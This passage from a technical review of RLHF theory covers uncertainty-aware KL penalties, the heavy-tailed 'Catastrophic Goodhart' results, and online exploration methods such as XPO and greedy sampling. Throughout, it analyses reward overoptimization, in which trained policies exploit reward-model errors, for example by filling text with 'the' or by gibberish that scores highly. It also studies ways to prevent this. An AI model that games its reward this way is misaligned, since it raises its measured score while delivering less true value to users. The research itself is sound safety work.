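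Theorem 4.3 does not cover RAPO, partly because RAPO uses the variance of each response but ignores the covariances. Suppose each trained reward model also adds its own constant to all three scores, and this constant has a variance of 4. The full covariance matrix accounts for this shared shift, so the theorem's risk stays at 21%. The individual variances rise to 8, 4.25 and 4.25, which makes the responses look almost equally uncertain. Dividing by these variances gives a risk of 29% and loses most of the benefit. Centering each reward model's scores before computing the variances would reduce this problem.

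The KL penalty causes another mismatch because it makes a response's change in probability proportional to its reference probability, whereas the best step in the theorem does not depend on the reference policy. The two agree for small steps from a uniform reference policy with the weighted center, but language models are far from uniform. Training also takes many steps, which together can move the policy far outside the region where the theorem holds.

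Dividing by the variance also makes the method sensitive to underestimates of it. With ten independent Gaussian scores, the sample variance is less than a quarter of the true variance a little over 1% of the time, and the response then gets more than four times its proper weight. Pan and colleagues limit this effect in their own reweighting method, whose factor never exceeds 1. They compute the factor by splitting the variance of the rewards in a group of responses into real differences and measurement noise.

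### Dividing by the variance or subtracting it

The variance penalty used with ensembles replaces r̂ with r̂ − λσ². Unlike division, it assumes that uncertain responses are worse than they look. The next table compares small steps in the three-response example with λ = 0.5. The second column reverses the true rewards to (2, 1.5, 1), making the uncertain response the best.

| Method | Risk if the uncertain response is worst | Risk if it is best |
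|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate, unweighted region | 31% | 31% |
| Plain estimate, covariance region | 21% | 21% |
| Variance subtracted, unweighted region | 8% | 66% |

In the first column, subtracting the penalty beats the theorem's minimum. This does not contradict the theorem, because that minimum is only over trust regions applied to the plain estimate. In the second column, the penalty pushes the policy away from the best response, and training usually makes the policy worse.

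Subtraction therefore suits situations where uncertain responses are likely to be bad. This is plausible late in training, when optimization has already selected responses for their high estimated rewards. The pessimistic theorems also depend on subtraction, because they use a lower bound on the true reward to limit the suboptimality gap. Division does not produce a lower bound, so it offers no comparable protection against a large loss.

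One kind of subtraction leads to the same direction as the covariance region. It penalizes the whole policy change instead of each response, and maximizes

r̂ᵀd − b√(dᵀΣd).

This is the elliptical penalty from the linear methods, with the reference policy as the baseline. In 2024, Gopalan justified variance-aware training as maximizing a lower bound on reward, and the 2025 version proves such a bound. However, the bound's stated confidence falls as the penalty grows, while the proof implies that it should rise.

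With the elliptical penalty, the penalized gain is positive only if Ŝ, the value of S computed from the estimated rewards, exceeds b. Otherwise the best choice is to keep the reference policy. With three responses, b = 2.45 keeps the probability of a harmful move below 5%. In the example, the policy would then stay at the reference about 90% of the time, and each of those cases counts as a failure under degradation risk. The trust region always moves the policy, with a 21% chance of moving it in the wrong direction.

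### Bandit and language-model experiments

In their 2025 bandit simulations, Banerjee and colleagues varied how much the error variances differed between responses. When they drew the error variances from the range 3 to 100, the variance of the true reward was about 16 times lower for the variance-aware policies than for the unweighted ones. With a range of 3 to 10, it was only 1.5 times lower. This agrees with the theorem, which predicts no benefit when all responses are equally uncertain. But a lower variance of the true reward does not by itself establish a lower risk, because a policy that hardly changes also has a low variance.

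The language model experiments used 80 policies trained with standard PPO and 80 trained with the variance-weighted KL penalty for each combination of policy model and reward source. GPT-2 was trained on the average score of the ten reward models, and a larger Llama-3-8B reward model supplied the true reward. For the other policy models, a language model acted as the reward model by giving an interval, on a scale from 1 to 100, for how a diverse population would judge a text's aesthetic value. The training reward was drawn at random from that interval, and the true reward was its midpoint.

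| Policy | Reward source | Risk, standard PPO | Risk, variance-aware | Mean true reward, standard PPO | Mean true reward, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.41 | 29.21 | 29.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.07 | 33.09 | 33.06 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 45.97 | 45.98 |
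| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.24 | 28.37 | 28.36 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.16 | 32.12 | 32.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 46.01 | 46.00 |

The measured risk fell in all seven cases, while the average true reward hardly changed. Four of the reductions are too large to be due to chance. The other three are only 5 to 7 percentage points. The paper reports p-values below 0.05 for them, but a standard one-sided test with 80 policies per method gives values of about 0.19 to 0.24.

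The variance-aware method made improvements over the reference policy more reliable, but the improvements were very small. If the outcomes were roughly normal, the reported risks and variances imply average gains of no more than about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale.

These experiments hardly test the theorem's assumptions. In the six cases with intervals, the noisy rewards are centered on the true reward and have a known variance by construction. Training also draws a new noisy reward each time, so the errors tend to average out, whereas a trained reward model repeats its error whenever it scores the same response. In the GPT-2 case, all 80 runs used the same ten reward models, so the outcomes differed because of randomness in PPO, while the theorem concerns randomness in the reward estimate.

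In a further test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, narrowing the reward scale from 1–100 to 1–10 made the uncertainty more uniform across responses. The ratio of the variances of the two methods' results fell from about 4.5 to 1.8, consistent with the bandit simulations.

In the current version, Banerjee and colleagues test RAPO on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, and add a baseline that subtracts the variance from the reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, the degradation risk, which is the share of runs that failed to improve on the reference policy, was 0.05 to 0.07 for RAPO and 0.28 to 0.64 for standard PPO.

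## KL penalties when the reward error has heavy tails

The degradation-risk theorem of Banerjee and colleagues assumes Gaussian errors, which makes enormous errors practically impossible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, drop that assumption. They prove that if enormous errors are common enough, a policy can reach any estimated reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no gain in true reward.

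### Light and heavy tails

The reward error X of a response drawn from the reference policy is its estimated reward minus its true reward. X has a heavy right tail if P(X > t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(at) P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every a > 0. Otherwise the tail is light. Gaussian and exponential errors are both light-tailed. A standard Gaussian error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ responses, and an exponential error with mean 1 exceeds 10 about once in 22,000. If P(X > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1, the tail is heavy, and the error exceeds 10 once in 100 responses.

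### The price of a rare, enormous error

With this t⁻² tail, errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million responses and average 20,000. Suppose a new policy gives such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise answers as the reference policy does. The mean error rises by about 20, and the KL divergence is

0.001 log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.0105.

At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.001, against a gain of 20. Rarer and larger errors are cheaper still.

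| Errors above | New probability | Rise in mean | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 20 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.011 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 | 50 |

For a standard Gaussian error, the smallest KL divergence that raises the mean by g is g²/2, achieved by shifting the whole distribution. Raising the mean by 10 requires a KL divergence of 50, and raising it by 20 requires 200. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when the reward's tails are no heavier than Gaussian, no algorithm can increase the reward faster than the square root of the KL divergence.

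Moving a small probability p onto errors X above t adds at least about pt to the mean error and at most about p log(1/P(X > t)) to the KL divergence. The KL divergence per point of reward gained is therefore at most about log(1/P(X > t))/t. As t increases, this bound grows for a Gaussian error, stays at 1 for an exponential error with mean 1, and falls to zero for a heavy-tailed error.

### The heavy-tail theorem

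Kwa and colleagues write the estimated reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward (which they call utility) and X is the error. Their theorem for language models requires U to be heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy, and to depend only on the finished text. Under these conditions, for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean estimated reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

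The proof applies the construction above to whole responses. It multiplies the probability of every response scoring above t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. A policy can produce this distribution one token at a time, and the per-token KL divergences add up to the KL divergence of the whole response.

A second theorem shows that if the true reward V is light-tailed under the reference policy, a small KL divergence can raise its mean only slightly. For a standard Gaussian V, a divergence of 0.0105 allows a rise of at most 0.14. So when V is light-tailed and the error U is heavy-tailed, there are policies whose estimated reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero and their true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. These results do not require U and V to be independent.

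The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. A response that appears once in 100 million samples may never come up during training. Training is more likely to find such a policy if it can raise the reward gradually, as it did when Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with PPO. Their reward included an artificial heavy-tailed error based on the number of times "the" appeared. They adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.5, but the estimated reward still passed a billion and the responses filled up with the word "the".

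### Light tails need independence too

In the positive theorem, the mean true reward of the best policy for a given β goes to infinity as β approaches zero. The theorem assumes that X and V are light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution. It also needs X and V to be independent, which the paper's discussion makes clear but the formal statement omits. The tails must also be lighter than every exponential. With an exponential error of mean 1, for example, no best policy exists for β ≤ 1.

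The last step of the printed proof assumes the conclusion, but the result follows from the independence of V and X. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(V/β) exp(X/β). Under independence, the second factor has the same average at every value of V, so V has the same distribution under the best policy as it would if the reward model were perfect. If V is Gaussian with variance a, its mean rises by a/β however noisy the reward model is. The noise only increases the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

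Light tails guarantee little when the error depends on the true reward V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, but nearly all the very high scores come from responses with V between −1 and 1. Selecting for high scores therefore brings the true reward to about 1 (the paper gives 0) and no further.

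The outcome can be worse than that. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let V and X be jointly Gaussian with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses with an estimated reward above a high threshold m, the mean true reward is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume a > b, which keeps this quantity positive. It can be negative if the error varies more than the true reward. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the mean true reward is about −m/4. The best KL-penalized policy then has a mean true reward of −0.5/β, which falls without limit as the penalty weakens, even though every tail is Gaussian.

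This kind of dependence probably matters more in practice than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and they suggest dependence as the reason Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization.

### Keeping only high scores

The tail also matters when a method keeps only responses that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove two results for this case, both assuming that the error is independent of the true reward V. If the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stronger sense and sufficiently heavier than V's, the mean true reward returns to its original level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and V has no upper bound, the mean true reward grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the error's tail determines whether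 optimizing a flawed measure helps or harms.

A very high score can come from a high V or a large error. If V is standard Gaussian and the error has tail probability t⁻², the error exceeds 100 once in 10,000 responses, while V exceeds 100 with probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. A score of 100 therefore gives almost no information about V.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection with N up to 65,536. With Gaussian errors, the true reward of the selected response kept rising with N. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it usually peaked at an N of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined.

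### Measured tails

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. They scored 30,000 random-token sequences with each model, and 16,000 Llama-2-7B-chat responses with Starling. They then compared the scores with Gaussian and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which stabilizes if the tail follows a power law.

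The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for Llama's responses looked Gaussian. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than Gaussian. The Llama result is more relevant because a KL penalty measures distance from a language model, not from random text.

In a direct search for token sequences that Starling scores highly, the best one scored only about 2 points above average, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points. If rewards were Gaussian, the same divergence could raise the mean reward by about five standard deviations.

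These tests can miss a heavy tail. If one response in a million had an enormous error, 16,000 samples would have a 98% chance of containing none of them. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The tests also measured the estimated reward rather than its error, so heavy tails in V and X could in principle cancel. A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score, so it can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but its scores might still follow a heavy-tailed curve far enough to matter in practice.

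Later measurements have not settled this. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. All ten score distributions were right-skewed, with skewness between 0.07 and 1.76. Light tails could easily produce these values, since an exponential distribution has a skewness of 2. Random sampling can also miss extreme scores completely. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave average scores of −3.4 to random tokens, 17.5 to GPT-5's answers and 43.8 to gibberish optimized without a KL penalty.

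### Penalties that grow faster than KL

The chi-squared divergence in the table stays at 50 while the KL divergence vanishes, for the same reason that it handles poor coverage better. Both belong to the Rényi family,

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α]/(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals the logarithm of the coverage measure C(π). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any α above 1, bounding D_α also bounds the rise in estimated reward if the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0. Tails with θ below 1 are heavy, so the result covers cases where bounding KL does not bound the rise.

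The theorem excludes power laws such as t⁻². For those, Hölder's inequality bounds the rise in mean error if the error has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). A t⁻² tail meets this condition for every α above 2, but not at α = 2, because its variance is infinite. If a policy makes four shifts at widely spaced thresholds, each half the size of those in the table, the mean error rises by 40 instead of 20 at the same chi-squared divergence. Adding more thresholds increases the rise slowly but without limit.

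Zhang and colleagues tested KL and Rényi penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They raised the reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but makes the tail heavy. A stronger reward model stood in for the true reward. Its score rose and then collapsed under KL, but usually rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10. Because β was 1 throughout and D_α increases with α for any given policy, part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall. They present the experiment as a stress test and note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

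Other proposals address related problems. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the reward tail for each prompt and uses the estimate to choose a penalty between KL and chi-squared. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, though, and a "heavy tail" means that many responses score near the maximum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies whose responses the reward model scores accurately, instead of keeping the policy close to its starting point.

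### Methods that assume Gaussian or bounded errors

Banerjee and colleagues model the noise in repeated reward estimates of the same response as Gaussian. This section concerns errors across different responses, which can have heavy tails even when the noise on each response is Gaussian. If some responses have far larger error variances than others, the pooled errors can follow a Student-t distribution, which is a mixture of Gaussians.

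The variance penalty from the ensemble methods can help in that case. If a response's error is Gaussian with known variance σ², subtracting σ²/(2β) from its reward makes the average of exp(corrected error/β) exactly 1, however large σ is. But if the errors of individual responses have t⁻² tails, their variance is infinite, so neither the variance penalty nor the covariance trust region is defined.

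The guarantees for RPO, the chi-squared method and PEPO assume a bounded reward, which rules out unlimited errors. They weaken as the reward bound R_max grows, so they would be useless if R_max were large enough to allow rare, enormous rewards.

Developers can enforce a bound by clipping the reward. With a cap of 100, producing responses that score at the cap 0.1% of the time adds at most 0.1 to the mean, so the policy can no longer reach arbitrarily high mean reward with a small KL divergence. However, if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, clipping introduces a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, where clipping would remove the incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

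Bounding the reward error also doesn't guarantee that the true reward goes up. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is D, the mean of any quantity with range R can rise or fall by at most R√(D/2). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple case with a good response worth 0 and rare bad responses worth −1 that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model scores the good response 0 and the bad ones 1, and the reference policy gives a bad response 0.1% of the time. The best KL-penalized policy gives a bad response 0.7% of the time at β = 0.5 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the mean true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96, even though no error is larger than 2.

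Correctness can also fall while reward rises when rewards are pass/fail. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) observed this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* when they trained a language model against a checker that accepts some wrong answers. The exact KL-penalized solution would not lower correctness if the checker accepts every correct answer, because it multiplies the probability of all accepted answers by the same factor. Real training can depart from that solution, since an update that favors correct answers may favor wrongly accepted ones more.

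A stronger KL penalty can also lower accuracy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was suppressing wrongly accepted answers by itself. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 returned the model to its original mix of correct and wrongly accepted answers and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

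## Gathering new comparisons to reduce reward uncertainty

The guarantees so far assume a fixed set of comparisons. Developers can also collect new ones during training by having raters compare the current policy's own responses. Methods for this online setting often steer the policy towards responses whose reward is poorly known, rather than away from them, so that raters can judge them. A 2025 proof shows that plain reward estimates are enough under a KL penalty, without such steering, but its bound grows exponentially as β shrinks.

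### Rounds of training and regret

Online training runs in T rounds. In each round the method draws two responses to a prompt, a rater picks one, and the method updates the policy. Regret adds up how far the policy falls short in each round:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_t)].

Here J_β is the true reward minus the KL penalty, π*_β is the policy that maximizes J_β, and π_t is the policy in round t. Over 10,000 rounds, the average shortfall per round is 0.01 if regret equals √T and about 0.0009 if it equals log T.

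When the policy generates the responses being compared, new comparisons can correct an overestimated reward much faster than an underestimated one. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, β = 0.1, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse response 0.5 above the better one. The policy then gives the worse response over 99% of the time. If the model overrates the worse response, raters see that response constantly and its estimated reward soon falls. If the model instead underrates the better response, the policy gives that response only about once in 150 times, or once in 22,000 at β = 0.05, so the evidence that would correct the estimate arrives slowly.

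Optimistic methods judge each response by a high but plausible estimate of its reward. The policy does well if that estimate is right, and the raters' choices lower the estimate if it is too high.

### A good response that plain sampling misses

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that sampling from the current policy can fail for a very long time. They study online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, adds the comparison to the data and minimizes the DPO loss again. Their example has one prompt and two responses with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the reference policy gives the better response with probability e^(−1/(8β)).

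As long as every pair contains the worse response twice, the comparisons provide no information, so every policy has the same loss. If ties go to the reference policy, the trained policy stays there. With probability about 37%, this continues for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, and every policy during those rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8.

That is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The duration depends on the size of the rewards relative to β, so with rewards five times as large, the failure would also last about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.05.

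### A second policy that seeks out uncertainty

The online method of Xiong and colleagues uses two policies. The main policy is greedy: it maximizes the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. A second policy, the "enhancer", supplies the other response in each comparison. Rewards are linear in d features, as in their offline method, and φ_π is again the average feature vector of a policy's responses. In each round the enhancer is the policy π′ that maximizes

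‖φ_π′ − φ_main‖_{M⁻¹},

where M now sums the evidence from all earlier rounds. This norm is large when few comparisons have tested the difference between the two policies. The enhancer must also satisfy β KL(π′ ‖ π_main) ≤ f‖φ_π′ − φ_main‖_{M⁻¹}, where f is the margin of error of the fitted weights. It may therefore move far from the main policy only if there is enough to learn by doing so.

The proof depends on this constraint. The best policy satisfies it with high probability, so the enhancer's uncertainty is at least as large as the uncertainty about the best policy, which limits the main policy's gap. The enhancer's uncertainty cannot stay large, because each comparison adds evidence in the direction it tests. For 2,048 features and λ = 1, differences of length at most 1 can have an uncertainty norm above 1 at most about 7,900 times.

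The resulting theorem requires no coverage from earlier data. After about d log d rounds with d/(γ²ε²) comparisons each, where γ is, as before, the smallest slope of the logistic function, at least one of the main policies has a J_β within a constant times ε of the best value. For d = 2,048 features, ε = 0.1 and weights of length at most 1, this takes over 100 billion comparisons in about 20,000 rounds. Xiong and colleagues note that developers typically repeat RLHF weekly, and at that pace 20,000 rounds would take almost 400 years.

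A simpler version takes the second response from the reference policy. It needs an initial dataset that covers the difference between the best policy and the reference policy and is about as large as the data collected online. Xiong and colleagues consider this size realistic because Llama 2's developers combined 1.5 million open-source comparisons with about 1.4 million new ones.

Neural networks have no such uncertainty formula, so developers pair responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, vary the sampling temperature, or compare the best of n responses with an ordinary one. These methods make the two responses differ, but none selects the responses whose reward is least certain. Best-of-n selects responses the reward model already rates highly.

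### An exploration bonus in the DPO loss

Xie and colleagues avoid the uncertainty formula. Their method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. It then minimizes the DPO loss plus

α Σ log π(reference response),

summed over all rounds so far. RPO's imitation term raises the probability of the baseline's responses. This term has the opposite sign, so it lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses and pushes the policy towards others.

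Rearranging DPO's formula for a reward r and its best policy π_r shows why this amounts to optimism:

β log π_r(a | x) = r(x, a) + β log π_ref(a | x) − β log Z_r(x).

As in RPO, β log Z_r(x) is the best achievable penalized reward under r. If log π_r is low on average over the reference policy's responses, the best achievable penalized reward is therefore far above the reference policy's reward. Among rewards that fit the comparisons equally well, XPO selects the one that allows the largest improvement over the reference policy. This breaks the tie in the two-response example, so XPO switches to the better response after a single round.

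The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy from T rounds has a gap in J_β of at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T).

It assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class Π contains π*_β, and that |log(π/π_ref)| is at most V_max/β for every policy π in Π. The coverability of the class, C_cov, is the smallest number such that, for some distribution μ, no policy in Π gives any response more than C_cov times as often as μ does. Concentrability measures the same ratio, but against the distribution of the existing data instead of the best possible μ. In the example with β = 0.01, coverability is at most 2 because μ can split evenly between the two responses. The concentrability of always giving the better response, measured against the reference policy, is about 268,000.

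Coverability can be large for language models. For a single prompt, it is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability any policy in the class assigns to that response. If the class contains, for each of a million responses, a policy that produces it half the time, C_cov is at least 500,000. A more general version of the theorem uses a measure that, for linear rewards, grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

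The bound is also loose. With R_max = V_max = 1, C_cov = 2, two policies, T = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is about 3.6, while the reference policy is already within 1 of the best. The theorem further assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of the loss in each round. The bonus makes the loss nonconvex even for simple policy classes, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as β approaches zero.

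### Why plain estimates can be enough

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee without a bonus. Their method fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the policy π ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/β) directly. Like the simpler version of Xiong and colleagues' method, it draws one response from this policy and one from the reference policy, but it needs no initial dataset.

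The proof uses two properties of the KL-penalized problem. First, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each response's probability under every candidate policy between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Every response the reference policy can give therefore keeps a nonzero probability, so the policy continues to explore without a separate exploration mechanism.

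Second, the penalty reduces the effect of small reward errors. Without it, an error of e can make the policy choose a response that is worse by e. With it, the policy changes smoothly with the estimated reward, and near the optimum a small change has almost no effect on J_β. The gap from the optimal J_β is therefore at most the mean squared reward error divided by β. After n comparisons the squared error is of order 1/n, so the gaps over T rounds add up to order log T, whereas gaps of order 1/√n would add up to order √T.

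For Bradley–Terry choices, the proof bounds the regret by

(4e/β) e^(2/β) d_E log(N T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension d_E measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising given the earlier ones, and for linear rewards it is roughly proportional to the number of features. Wu and colleagues also cover general preferences, which need not come from any reward. The regret is again logarithmic in T, but the constant grows as e^(9/β)/β³.

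Offline, the same greedy policy comes within ε of the best value of J_β if the number of comparisons is at least

(6e/β) e^(2/β) C log(N/δ)/ε.

C is the largest value, over all pairs of responses, of a pair's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability in the data. The data need to cover only the reference policy, because the ratio limit extends that coverage to every candidate. C is 1 if the reference policy generated both responses in every pair.

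The proof divides by the smallest slope of the logistic function when it should divide by the square of that slope, so both bounds are about five times too small. The proof of the offline bound also applies the ratio limit twice when once is enough, so e^(2/β) could be reduced to e^(1/β).

### The price of a small β

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the online bound next to one for an optimistic method that learns from direct scores. Both bounds grow logarithmically with T but depend on β very differently.

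| β | Factor for plain sampling, e^(2/β)/β | Factor for optimism, 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion | 10 |
| 0.05 | about 5 × 10^18 | 20 |

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The two-response example suggests that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Until the estimate moves the policy away from the reference, their sampler also draws both responses from the reference policy, so with the same tie-breaking it gets stuck for just as long. But the exponent in this example is only 1/(8β), so the true factor may be far smaller than the one in the bound.

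Ji and colleagues also show that logarithmic regret requires a large enough penalty weight β. For K responses with direct scores, their optimistic method has a regret of about K log²T/β over T rounds when β is at least √(K/T), and no method can do better than order K log T/β. Below that threshold, regret is of order √(KT) whatever the value of β, as in problems without a penalty. With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is β = 0.1.

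*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the eluder dimension from the regret bound for plain sampling. Any two candidate policies have probability ratios of at most e^(2/β), so a reward model that was accurate on the responses of past policies is also fairly accurate on those of the current one. For direct scores, this gives a regret of order (1/β)e^(2/β) log T log(NT/δ), and the paper extends the approach to comparisons. Plain sampling then has a better bound than optimism only when e^(2/β) is below the eluder dimension. Ignoring logarithms, this requires β above about 0.26 for a dimension of 2,048 and above about 0.10 for a dimension of one billion. Because this compares upper bounds, it does not show which method performs better at a given β.

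For penalties other than KL, the optimistic method in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* adds a bonus to the estimated reward and compares each new response with one from the previous round's policy.

### How this fits with the failure of greedy optimization

Zhu and colleagues proved that greedy optimization can fail offline no matter how many comparisons there are, while Wu and colleagues proved that it succeeds offline. The two results are compatible because they differ in coverage, target and the size of their constants.

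Coverage explains the failure in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example. If the reference policy gives all four responses equally often, C is infinite because a₄ never appears in the data. Even if a₄ is excluded, a₃ appears only once in n comparisons, so C grows in proportion to n and extra data do not improve the bound. The KL penalty alone does not prevent the failure. At β = 1, the greedy policy still loses about 0.60 on the penalized objective because of the unlucky comparison.

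In Huang and colleagues' example against DPO, the reference policy generated the responses, so C is 1 and the theorem applies. The odds of the worthless response against the safe one are e^(1/(2β))/n. For a fixed β, these odds approach zero as n grows, but at β = 0.05 the worthless response is more likely until n passes about 22,000. The failure persists for every n only because Huang and colleagues let β shrink as the dataset grows.

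A developer who cares about true reward has a reason to shrink β, because a policy within ε of the best value of J_β can fall short of the true reward of a comparator π* by as much as ε + β KL(π* ‖ π_ref). If the comparator is best-of-16 sampling, the KL divergence is at most 1.84, so keeping the second term below 0.1 may require β ≈ 0.054. The factor e^(2/β) is then about 10^16, and even e^(1/β) is about 90 million. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, the exponential factor stays manageable, but the guaranteed gap in true reward falls only as 1/log n, the same rate that Huang and colleagues proved for DPO in their example.

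### Sampling with and without a bonus

Wu and colleagues compared plain sampling with optimism in simulations with six responses and five-dimensional features. Regret grew at a similar rate for both and was slightly higher for plain sampling. They used β = 1, where every candidate policy gives each response at least 37% as often as the reference policy does. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about small β, where the theory predicts a difference.

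Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at β = 0.1. In each of three training rounds, a preference model instead of people labeled a large batch of new pairs. Iterative DPO used the same setup without the bonus. The first two benchmarks in the table measure chat quality, and GSM8K measures school mathematics.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
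| Starting model | 9.1% | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 23.7% | 20.1% | 72.1% |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.7% | 23.2% | 75.5% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4% | 27.2% | 76.0% |
| DPO on the best and worst of 8 responses | 31.7% | 23.1% | 78.6% |

After three rounds, XPO leads iterative DPO by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with another random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The last row shows a model from earlier work that explores by generating eight responses per prompt and comparing the best with the worst. It uses four times as many responses as XPO and beats it on two of the three benchmarks.

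The experiment also departs from the theorem. Xie and colleagues sampled both responses from the current policy, although they explain that this can prevent adequate exploration when β is small. They also halved the bonus weight α after the first round and set it to zero in the third, so the final round was ordinary DPO on data that the earlier bonuses had helped to collect.

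## Assumptions that the guarantees share

The methods promise different things under different conditions, and few experiments ran the exact algorithm that a theorem covers.

| Method | Promise | Comparator | Model of error | Coverage condition | Tested as proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, pessimistic maximum likelihood | Small gap in true reward | Any policy | Bradley–Terry choices, linear reward | Data cover the comparator's features | Yes, in a small simulation |
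| Liu and colleagues, RPO | Small gap in true reward | Any policy | Bradley–Terry choices, convex class of bounded rewards | Data cover the comparator and the baseline | No, neural networks are not convex classes |
| Huang and colleagues, χPO | Small gap in true reward | Any policy | Bradley–Terry choices, bounded reward | Reference policy wrote the data and covers the comparator | No, mostly a weaker penalty, and other models' responses |
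| Barla and colleagues, PEPO | Small gap in KL-penalized reward | Any policy | Bradley–Terry choices, finite table of responses | Data from any source cover the comparator | Mostly not, minimum taken at each token |
| Hahami and colleagues, ensemble reward | Exact solution of a worst-case problem, no bound on true reward | None | Any distribution over rewards | None | Special cases such as the minimum |
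| Banerjee and colleagues, covariance region | Lowest degradation risk among small quadratic regions | Reference policy | Gaussian noise around the true reward, known covariance | None | No, RAPO ignores the covariances |
| Xiong and colleagues, two online policies | One policy close to the best penalized reward | Best KL-penalized policy | Bradley–Terry choices, linear reward | None, the method collects its own data | No, heuristics replace the uncertainty formula |
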